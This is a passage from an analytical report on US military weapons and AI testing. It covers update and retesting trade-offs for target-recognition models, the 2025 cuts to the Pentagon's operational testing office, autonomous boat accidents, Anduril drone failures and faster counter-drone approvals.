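The army could instead employ three test teams and start a new test each month. Analysts would still get a new version every 30 days, but each would be tested and 90 days old, two months past the limit. If each release makes 3 per cent fewer mistakes than the last, a model two releases behind makes about 6 per cent more. If one release in ten has a fault that doubles its mistakes, and testing would catch it, using untested versions adds 10 per cent more mistakes on average, so waiting is better. If only one release in twenty has such a fault, the increase is 5 per cent, and using untested versions is slightly better. To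 choose between the two, the army needs to know how often new versions turn out worse, which it learns by testing them.

Reusing evidence can also shorten the tests. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 vehicles, the three-divided-by-n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Collecting and labelling 3,000 pictures may take weeks, but the same pictures can be used to test later versions. Each new version has to be scored again, which takes hours.

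Comparing the two versions takes even less work. The testers run both on 30,000 unlabelled vehicles, and the versions disagree about 18. There are only two possible labels, so one version must be wrong in each disagreement. Analysts check those 18 pictures and find that the new version was wrong 12 times and the old one 6 times. The new version therefore made six more mistakes, or 0.02 per cent of the 30,000 vehicles. If the old version's error rate was below 0.1 per cent, the new one's should be below about 0.12 per cent, ignoring sampling error in the comparison.

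This already exceeds the benchmark, but by so little that a busy official could overlook it. Five such updates would raise the upper limit to 0.2 per cent, twice what the army allowed, though no single update would look alarming. The army should therefore compare each version with the original benchmark and repeat the full test at intervals.

Other evidence would carry over to different degrees:

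| Evidence from the old version | Value for the new one |
|---|---|
| Withheld test pictures | Reusable until the developer sees them or the terrain, season or enemy equipment changes |
| Tests of cameras, displays and the network | Mostly reusable if the connections to the model stay the same |
| Attempts to deceive the model | Testers must repeat them, because a new version may have new weaknesses |
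| Trials with analysts | Reusable only if the new version makes similar kinds of mistake |
| Tests of a separate safety program | Reusable as long as nobody changes that program |

The last kind is the most useful. A separate program could, for example, block every target outside the area a commander has marked, whichever model suggested it. The army would test that program once and reuse the evidence for many versions of the model. The switches in nuclear warheads work similarly, blocking stray energy whatever its source. The program would not stop the model from mislabelling something inside the permitted area, so the army would still have to test the model.

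The services often do not reuse each other's test evidence, even for the same model. Courtney gives the example of an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Air Force has certified it and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers have no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. A common standard of evidence could save months without removing any tests. The August instruction moves towards this for security checks by requiring officials who authorise software to accept standard evidence from other parts of the department.

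### Chinese testing rules

The argument for speed depends partly on how carefully rivals test their systems. NSPM-11 claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but it cites no Chinese rule or test result. Courtney traces the American policy to the national AI development plan China published in 2017. Neither document describes what the Chinese armed forces require before they field an AI system, so neither is evidence that Chinese testing is stricter or looser than American testing.

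American officials may know more than they have published. NSPM-11 orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including the policies that govern it.

Reliable information about Chinese testing would help the Pentagon judge the 30-day limit. If Chinese testers spent six months on a comparable model, the Pentagon could test for three months and still field its version first. If they spent a week, the limit would not guarantee a lead, but the Chinese system might fail more often. Leaving those failures out of an estimate of overmatch would exaggerate the threat.

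### Whether speed and safeguards can go together

Nguyen and Horowitz give two fairly favourable readings of NSPM-11 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that it requires both speed and safeguards, with no need to trade one for the other.

Speed can make a system safer. Faster delivery of the corrected Patriot software might have saved the soldiers killed at Dhahran in 1991. Directive 3000.09 requires quick reprogramming for this reason. But a correction to one known fault is much easier to check than a new model, which may behave differently in every task.

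Nguyen calls the standard in NSPM-11 precise, which seems too generous because its four definitions set no pass marks. He also writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. For now, the Pentagon's deadlines are much easier to verify than its safeguards. A project leader has to explain a delay at the next monthly review, but may never find out that a new model is slightly less reliable than the old one.

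Michael Horowitz used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under Directive 3000.09. He finds more continuity than change in NSPM-11, because it keeps people responsible for the use of AI, as the Biden administration's memorandum did. Officials had also expected the update to the directive. His main doubt is whether this White House will follow its own rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead reads NSPM-11 as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

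Horowitz is probably right about the testing rules, since both the directive and the manual date from the previous administration and NSPM-11 also requires rigorous testing. Hegseth's January memo made the larger change by altering what project leaders must report every month.

Advocacy groups were also divided over NSPM-11. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

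Evidence about what projects do in practice is still scarce. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report in which officials told GAO that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. GAO examined projects that included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. It had already found in 2023 that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI, so the race for speed cannot explain all of these lapses.

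## The Pentagon's testing office after the 2025 cuts

Rules on testing AI and other weapons protect troops only if someone checks that programmes follow them. The Pentagon's operational testing office is mainly responsible for this. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office with 30 civilians and 15 military staff.

The services run the trials, while the office judges whether their plans are adequate and analyses the results. The capacity to test limits the safety margin that a programme can demonstrate, even if the weapon stays the same. Twenty-two successful firings in a row would show with 90 per cent confidence that the imaginary coastal missile works at least nine times in ten. If the army could afford only 11, a perfect run would show with the same confidence only that it works at least 81 per cent of the time. If every firing took place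 in calm weather against ships that did no jamming, even 22 successes would prove little about how the missile would perform in battle. An experienced official who has time to read the draft test plan can spot that weakness.

### The May 2025 order

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid fielding of the best systems. Civilians without one of the 30 remaining posts were to receive notice within seven days, and all contractor support was to end in the same week. After 60 days the office could request contractors again, subject to the deputy secretary's review.

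Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year, but the order gives no calculation for the figure. It is about three-quarters of the $389 million shown in federal spending records for fiscal 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Much of the office's money had gone to outside experts, and the magazine estimated that 100 to 200 contract staff would leave. The saving equals about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon later requested for 2027.

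Hegseth justified the cuts partly by the need for a more lethal force, and the Pentagon spoke in a press release of preserving "our decisive advantage". The stated reasons therefore included military rivalry as well as saving money. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported that the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield had also at least partly triggered the order. That claim relies on unnamed sources, and the order does not mention Golden Dome.

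### How many posts the office lost

Published counts of the office's civilian staff before Hegseth's order range from 82 to 126, mainly because they measure different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The figure of 82 may leave out civilians on loan from the services, whom the order sent back.

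The main review of the cuts is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June. Its table of authorised civilian posts adds up to a different total again:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
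| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The missing 37 posts may have belonged to parts of the office that no longer exist, since the reorganisation abolished two directorates. The often-quoted fall from 126 to 30 posts describes the office's lowest point. It had regained 15 posts by January 2026, a recovery that Military Times (2026) dates to September 2025. At the start of 2026, the office had therefore lost 64 per cent of its authorised civilian posts if the starting figure was 126, or 49 per cent if it was 89.

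The recovery was uneven. The cyber team was almost back to its old size, while the team for land weapons, which would assess a new Sergeant York or MRAP, had 5 of its 19 posts.

### Fewer programmes and two months without data

The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The total had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The monitoring group POGO gives lower figures, 251 and 152, but shows a similar drop.

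The cuts don't account for all 92 programmes that left the office's oversight. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee some. The published findings don't include a count for each reason, so outsiders can't tell how many programmes still needed scrutiny.

The remaining staff had more to do even though the list of programmes was shorter. If the list still held 173 programmes in January 2026, the office had 23 to 45 per cent fewer authorised civilian posts per programme than before the order, depending on whether it started with 89 or 126 posts. These figures exclude contractors, who had done much of the technical analysis. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some of them in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare.

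Contractor support also ended suddenly. The research institute IDA manages the department's raw test data, and when work on its contract stopped, action officers lost access to the data for about two months, just as many of them were taking over programmes from departed colleagues. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

The office lost influence as well as staff. Its senior civilian deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services. After the cuts, action officers also served as deputies, at a lower grade. However, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

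### How a middle-tier programme can avoid operational testing

Congress requires operational tests before full production only for major programmes. The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons, falls outside the testing office's legal mandate. The office's director can add middle-tier programmes to its oversight list, but as of February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 such programmes. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes.

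Suppose the army starts the coastal missile as a middle-tier prototype. Pentagon policy still calls for operational testing, but the army can approve its own test plan unless the director adds the missile to the list. The army can then run ten firings in good weather, judge the missile ready and issue it to a unit. Congress receives no independent report. The legal requirement for operational testing may apply if the army later moves the missile to the traditional route for mass production, but troops will already depend on it by then.

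Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier in this way. They did not say that any service had done so, and a service may choose the route simply because it needs a weapon quickly. The services may have tested the other 95 or so programmes well, but without the testing office, outsiders have little way of knowing which ones.

One of the questions GAO raised for Congress was whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes.

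### The overhaul of November 2025

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider reform of procurement and said its organising principle was speed of delivery. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said at the National War College. Acquisition risk here is the risk that a purchase turns out late, expensive or disappointing, while operational risk is the danger to a force that lacks what it needs in war.

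This is the break-even rule with one side already judged to be larger. It makes sense for risks that stay inside the procurement system, such as paying for a prototype that fails. But an undiscovered fault becomes an operational risk as soon as troops receive the weapon. Buying the MRAP before its tests were finished mainly risked money, because the Pentagon had already checked the protection that troops needed most. The early CE-II interceptors, however, went on duty with a guidance fault that could have let a warhead through.

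In his memo on the reform, Hegseth told the department to reduce test oversight, streamline testing requirements and modernise test facilities. He also replaced program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". Under the existing safety rules, program executive officers accept accident risks rated Serious. If their successors inherit that duty, officials in a system organised around speed will also decide whether a hazard justifies delay. The order to the testing office had already weakened the outside check on such decisions.

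### Whether testing slows weapons down

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, a separate review published in December 2025, found that tests usually reveal delays that began elsewhere, although programmes often blame the testing. Officials make optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and testing shows that those assumptions were wrong, so cancelling a test would hide the problem without fixing it.

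The Pentagon had emphasised speed since it revised its procurement rules in January 2020. In 2019, major programmes were expected to take about 10 years on average to deliver a first capability, and by 2025 the average had risen to about 12. The two averages did not cover exactly the same programmes, but the new rules had not solved the problem of slow delivery.

GAO recommended testing earlier and more often, as leading companies do. If testers discover a weak connector only in the finished coastal missile, and it takes six months to redesign, the missile is six months late. If they find it two years earlier, engineers can redesign it while others work on the motor and the launcher, and the missile may still be on time. Testers should therefore help to plan a programme from the start and share results as they get them. Officials at the Air Force's test centre said that programmes had historically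 received findings only after the final report was signed.

GAO also wanted testers to have access to digital twins, computer models that engineers keep updated to match a real system. The Army already simulates its vehicle test ranges, so it can try vehicles in weather that does not occur during a live trial. As with the homeland interceptors, these models still need good data from real tests.

Pentagon policies on urgent purchases and software partly followed these practices. Policies for traditional and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not, and GAO found no evidence that the eight programmes it examined had adopted the practices. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but had addressed none by August 2026, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren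 (2026).

Hegseth's reform and GAO's advice both aim for faster delivery and fewer problems discovered late. But early testing needs experts at the start of a programme, which is hard to arrange with fewer testers. GAO did not assess the November memo, because the Pentagon issued it several months after receiving a draft of GAO's review.

### Whether the office duplicated other work

The Pentagon justified the cuts by saying that the services already had their own testers. In its press release, it said the order would remove redundancy, return the office to the role Congress intended and place more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed. He called the office valuable but burdensome, and thought it might make sense to scale back its remit, which had grown over the years. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, acknowledged that promoting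 new testing technology had become an unstated part of its work.

Some cuts may therefore have been reasonable, but a second evaluation is useful because it reviews the same tests as the first. In 1985 the Army and the testing office drew different conclusions from the same trials of the Sergeant York. Without the office, Weinberger would have had only the evaluations of the Army, which wanted the gun.

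William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that the Air Force's operational testers may find a fault but lack the influence to get it fixed, whereas a critical report from the independent office reaches Congress and the press.

The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing the internal review Hegseth relied on. It has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part. Congress told the testing office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

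### The annual reports go offline

On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the public links to 25 years of its annual reports. Its website now requires an official access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The concern is plausible, since AI can quickly combine details scattered across many reports. But removing the links did little to keep the old findings secret. Any serious adversary could have copied the reports years ago, and POGO found the files still at their old addresses on 17 August and published links to them. Withholding future reports would hide more from rivals, but it would also deny the public findings like those of the 2001 report, which judged the Predator ineffective and unsuitable.

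The law requires each annual report to have an unclassified version with no distribution controls. POGO argues that another statute obliges the Pentagon to post such reports online. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an older law listed the reporting duty among those due to end in 2021, but Congress has since removed the report's expiry date, and in December 2025 it ordered new material for the report.

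### How Congress responded

Congress passed its main response in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 904 requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until 30 September 2027, it also protects seven testing programmes, including those on cyber security, aircraft survivability and the effects of munitions. The secretary may cut one of them only after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

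Section 904 does not set a minimum number of staff or restore the lost posts, and its funding rule leaves room for argument about how much is enough. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. That cut would be hard to reconcile with section 904 unless the Pentagon can show that the office could do its job on a third of the money.

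A separate provision, section 219, requires the office to assess tests of the command system for homeland missile defence. The office will therefore have to examine part of Golden Dome, regardless of the reason for the 2025 cuts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would expand the office's duties by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The bill would also write the reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Pentagon's board for waiving AI rules could not waive them. In the same text, the committee urges the military to make the greatest possible use of these weapons.

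The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Near misses matter because they are usually more common than accidents. Ten V-22 gears failed without killing anyone before one caused the crash off Japan. A shared record could reveal such a pattern earlier, if units report honestly and someone has time to study the reports.

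These provisions had apparently not become law by early December 2026. The committee sent the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate on 15 June. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the two chambers had not agreed on a final text.

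### Whether the cuts have harmed troops

GAO documented a loss of oversight, but no case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of it. Action officers predicted that weapons would arrive with "undocumented" shortfalls. They know the work well but have an interest in restoring the office's staff.

The office's own reports would be a poor way to check the prediction. In fiscal 2004 the office found seven of 14 systems unsuitable. If it had examined only half of them, it would probably have found three or four unsuitable, but troops would still have received all seven unsuitable systems. A drop in critical reports after 2025 could therefore mean that weapons had improved or that fewer people were examining them.

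Field records would be better evidence. Researchers could compare breakdowns and accidents in weapons that left the oversight list with those in similar weapons that stayed on it, excluding programmes that had already finished testing. They would need several years of data, because many weapons tested in 2026 have not reached units yet and some faults matter only in combat.

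## Autonomous boats, drones and counter-drone weapons

Small drones and autonomous boats reach units much sooner than most weapons, so some of their faults are already visible. In US Navy tests in 2025, boats stalled, one hit another, and a man ended up in the water. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon shortened the approval process for weapons that jam or shoot down drones over American soil, in airspace that airliners also use.

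### Thousands of drones in two years

The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to offset China's advantage in numbers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that military leaders wanted swarms of drones that could slow a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, and that the $1 billion programme was to buy thousands for use in the air and at sea. The deadline was two years, according to the website Artificial Weapons.

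The Pentagon aimed to outperform a rival, but its public target was a number of drones by a set date, which it could have met with drones that seldom worked. The budget was also tight for the more ambitious designs. Ukraine's drone boats cost close to $250,000 each, while American ones can cost a few million dollars. A billion dollars would buy 4,000 boats at the Ukrainian price but only about 330 at $3 million, so the Pentagon could reach thousands only if most of the drones were cheap.

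When the two years were almost over, Reuters wrote that the Pentagon had yet to announce the first systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full count of what it delivered. It has since reorganised the work several times:

| Date | Organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | Counter-drone weapons, including Replicator's second phase, renamed Domestic Shield |
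| Mid-2026 | A single portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Buying decisions for most drones, except the largest aircraft and the Navy's medium-sized vessels |
| September 2026 | Project Agincourt | Preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command |

*Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (Joint Interagency Task Force 401, 2026) reports the change of name, and *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* (The Maritime Executive) describes the portfolio manager's powers.

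Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it should exist by 1 October 2027 and connect front-line units with companies so that both can adapt quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that lets Hegseth delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

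The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones used to destroy them. This is a relative-advantage requirement, and drones can meet it even if most of them miss. If a $50,000 drone hits its target one time in eight, each hit costs $400,000, which is still less than the cost of a $1 million target. This calculation leaves out any harm to bystanders from the seven drones that miss.

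### Boats that stalled and collided

Three accidents in 2025 became public:

| Date | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| May | More than a dozen of about 30 boats rejected their instructions and stopped, and crews towed them ashore overnight | A fault in the autonomy software |
| 23 June | A boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water | Someone accidentally sent a command that started the engine |
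| July | One boat stalled, and another hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck | A software fault in the stalled boat and errors by people |

The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* gives the cause of the June accident. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined in both June and July. Communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Each supplier can test its own part thoroughly and still miss a fault in how the parts connect.

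The boats in the May test used Lattice, a program made by the American company Anduril. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in a hostile blog post, *"Fake It till You Make It," Huh?* (2025), the boats stopped as a fail-safe. Stopping is safe for a boat alone on the water, but a dozen drifting boats were a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. In the July collision, a moving boat hit one that had stopped in its path. Reuters does not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid it.

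So many boats stopped in May that they almost certainly shared a fault. If each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of failing, the chance of 12 or more failures among 30 would be about one in 100 million. This matters for any programme that relies on having many craft, because a commander can tolerate some random losses, but a shared fault can stop half the swarm at once.

In a follow-up report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

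### What the Navy did next

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, responded most directly. After the July collision, it paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

The Navy mostly reorganised. On 3 September 2025 its secretary, John Phelan, paused nearly all contracting for robotic systems for 30 days and created new offices to run them, according to Particle.news' *Navy Moves to Centralize RAS Oversight, Pauses Contracts for 30-Day Sprint*. The admiral in charge of drone boats had already lost his job in May, but U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves PEO for Unmanned and Small Combatants* (2025) attributes this to a complaint upheld by the service's inspector general, not to the tests. Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone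 program* (2026) reported that a new head of robotic systems took over in December and was removed after eight months.

GAO sent Congress a secret report on the Navy's robotic systems in March 2025, before any of the three accidents, and released a public version in June 2026. Particle.news' *GAO says Navy must reorganize RAS investment to meet urgent fleet needs* summarises GAO's finding that a decade of inconsistent leadership and shifting priorities had kept the Navy from settling who was responsible for what. The Navy wanted the boats quickly because of competition with China, but that competition does not explain the confusion over responsibilities.

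None of these changes shows that the boats' software now works. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the type of boat that caused the July collision took part in its first live-fire exercise a year later. That is encouraging, but one exercise is little evidence of how often the boats stall.

The Navy seems to have been more careful with larger vessels. CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that seven companies began testing different unmanned systems at sea in summer 2026. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September the Navy chose three companies to build 30 medium-sized vessels at about $40 million each. A few months of testing at sea can reveal common faults before the Navy pays for a fleet, but probably not rare ones.

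### Failing in order to learn

Anduril answered its critics in November 2025 by admitting that "we do fail … a lot". Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company runs thousands of tests a year with more than 200 engineers at six sites, and regards failures as essential to progress. It says it fixed the fault behind the May incident before testing resumed. Hart adds in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion on a test range is better than one on a battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States outpace the Soviet Union.

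This argument is sound for tests meant to find faults, because a programme that never fails a test is probably making its tests too easy. But engineers learn from a failure only if they find the cause, change the design and repeat the test. To protect troops, they must do this before the weapon is issued.

Some of Anduril's examples meet that standard better than others. When Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, spun out of control in Germany in January 2025, the company traced the problem to a rotor and repaired it, and soldiers then flew the model successfully in the same exercise. A software fault made the launch tube of Anduril's Altius drone recoil dangerously, and the drone flew two days after engineers found the fault. By the formula for tests without failures, one successful flight shows with 90 per cent confidence only that the drone works at least one time in ten, so most of the reassurance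 has to come from knowing what caused the fault.

Two Altius drones crashed in November 2025 with no such explanation. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that one nosedived 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) into the ground in an Air Force test in Florida and a second spiralled down soon afterwards. On the day of the test, when the crashes were almost certainly still unexplained, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. Officials had presumably agreed the terms earlier, and the contract also covers testing, so some of the money may help to find the cause. But Taiwan's army had already received 131 Anduril drones that year.

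Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril called the incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours. Two crashes in 2,000 hours would be 100 per 100,000 hours, seven times the Predator's loss rate in its early years. The comparison is rough because there may have been other crashes and because an Altius carrying a warhead needs to survive only one flight. A buyer would learn more from the number of attempts and failures than from the total hours.

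Anduril's co-founder, Palmer Luckey, also helps shape demand. Hegseth named him one of three co-directors of Project Meridian, which is to identify the technology the American military will need.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Forces can stop a drone with a jammer, a gun, a laser or another drone, and each of these can harm bystanders. Jamming can disrupt the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing airliners. In August 2025 an Anduril interceptor drone crashed during a test in Oregon and started a 22-acre (9-hectare) fire, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

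Waiting also has a cost. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and in January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general issued a warning entitled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Hegseth responded to the threat with a memo dated 28 September, which the Pentagon published on 2 October. Its official summary, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lists four approvals to speed up:

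| Approval | Change |
|---|---|
| Permission to run on military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months for tested systems |
| Use of radio frequencies | A review of how to speed up requests, with software to help coordinate them |
| Weapons safety | No second review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
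| Legal review | Usually within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |

Officials may also give temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate a "low or manageable" risk. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.

Anyone who refuses a request must send the task force a written reason. A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, directs officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction mainly changed which lawyers receive completed reviews.

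In terms of the break-even rule, the memo requires officials to record the harm from waiting every time. The published summary does not require them to record the harm an approval might cause, although the MIL-STD-882E standard still requires someone to accept the remaining hazard. An official who expects to have to justify every refusal but few approvals has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

The summary does not name the official who accepts that hazard. According to the summary, the memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or allow compromises on public safety, so officials of the usual ranks presumably still accept it. Using the weapon is a separate decision. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, which summarises a December 2025 policy, commanders on the ground have discretion to act against drones in military airspace.

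### The same weapon at a different base

Reusing a safety review makes sense when nothing relevant has changed. The task force has helped by setting common test criteria, though DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the guidelines were not public. The task force also keeps a shared store of hazard assessments, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

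The danger to aircraft depends on where the weapon is. Suppose an anti-drone gun at a remote base, where two aircraft pass each hour, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down an airliner over the gun's life. Under MIL-STD-882E this is a Serious risk. If the army moves the gun to a base beside a busy airport, where 60 aircraft pass each hour, and all else stays the same, the chance rises to about 3 in 1,000. That is a High risk, which only the service's top procurement executive can accept. Because the gun and its configuration have not changed, the airport is protected only if officials treat the new site as a different use or a material change.

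The task force is to coordinate safety reviews with the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who also decides what to buy. As with the Pentagon's board for removing barriers to AI, an official responsible for quick delivery will take part in the safety process. Outside scrutiny may also be narrower, because in June 2026 the inspector general changed a planned evaluation of how the services followed the task force's rules on testing, buying and using this equipment into an *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

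### Balloons over El Paso

Approving the hardware is not enough, as an incident in February 2026 shows. Border agents at Fort Bliss, a Texas army base, fired a laser lent by the Pentagon at what they thought were drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the targets were metallic party balloons and that nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Soon afterwards the FAA temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles (18 kilometres) of El Paso's airport.

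There seems to be no report of aircraft damage, but the laser's crew had misidentified its target, and the people responsible for nearby aircraft did not know about the firing. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had similar problems. A more thorough review of the laser's design would not have corrected either problem.

On 9 November 2026, five departments, including Defense and Transportation, announced an agreement that addresses the second problem. According to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), the FAA will quickly assess the risks of proposed systems, supply data on unsafe conditions and recommend remedies. It can also impose its own protections, such as closing airspace.

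Closing airspace protects aircraft but leaves people on the ground exposed to falling drones and stray shots. The announcement does not mention any FAA power to forbid a weapon, and the departments have not published the agreement. Hegseth said that operations on the southern border had shown that the military could use lasers safely alongside civil aviation. The balloon incident on the same border nine months earlier makes that claim hard to accept without the records.

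### What carries over from Ukraine

Hegseth's model for the new command is Ukraine, where drone makers learn about faults as soon as they appear in combat. Anduril says its engineers work beside Ukrainian units every day and send out software updates as they go. Hardware changes take longer. The company sent about 40 early Ghost drones to Ukraine, where Russian jamming disrupted them, and the redesigned Ghost X did not reach the front until December 2023, nearly two years into the war.

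Ukrainian users can also stop using a product. The Wall Street Journal article quoted in *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* also reported that soldiers in Ukraine's SBU security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with later deliveries. According to a Ukrainian minister, 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine, so foreign suppliers had plenty of competition.

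Failure remained common. Anduril says that jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent early in the war. If attempts are independent, a unit would need 15 to 22 drones for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target. Using that many can be worthwhile when the drones are cheap and a war is already under way. As with the MRAP, users in Ukraine can also see the harm they suffer without the equipment.

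A peacetime force learns much more slowly than one at war. Suppose engineers believe an update has doubled the hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent. Checking this with the error limits used earlier for comparing missiles would take about 310 launches, half with each version. A brigade that launches 50 drones a day would finish in about a week, while a peacetime unit that launches 10 a month would need about two and a half years. The peacetime unit would also struggle to reproduce Russian jamming, because strong jamming at home can disrupt airliners.

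More testing could close part of this gap. The Pentagon could pay for hundreds of launches at a remote range and let soldiers work with the engineers there. It would also have time, which a Ukrainian brigade often lacks, to investigate each failure before issuing the drones.

Greater autonomy makes failures harder to notice. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled, so an operator notices when one stops responding. The United States wants swarms that move without human command, so nobody may be watching a particular boat or drone. Crashes and missed targets will still be obvious, but an attack on the wrong vehicle may look like a success. A brigade launching 50 drones a day would launch 3,000 in two months. That would be enough to show that such mistakes were rarer than one in a thousand, but only if somebody checked what every drone had hit.
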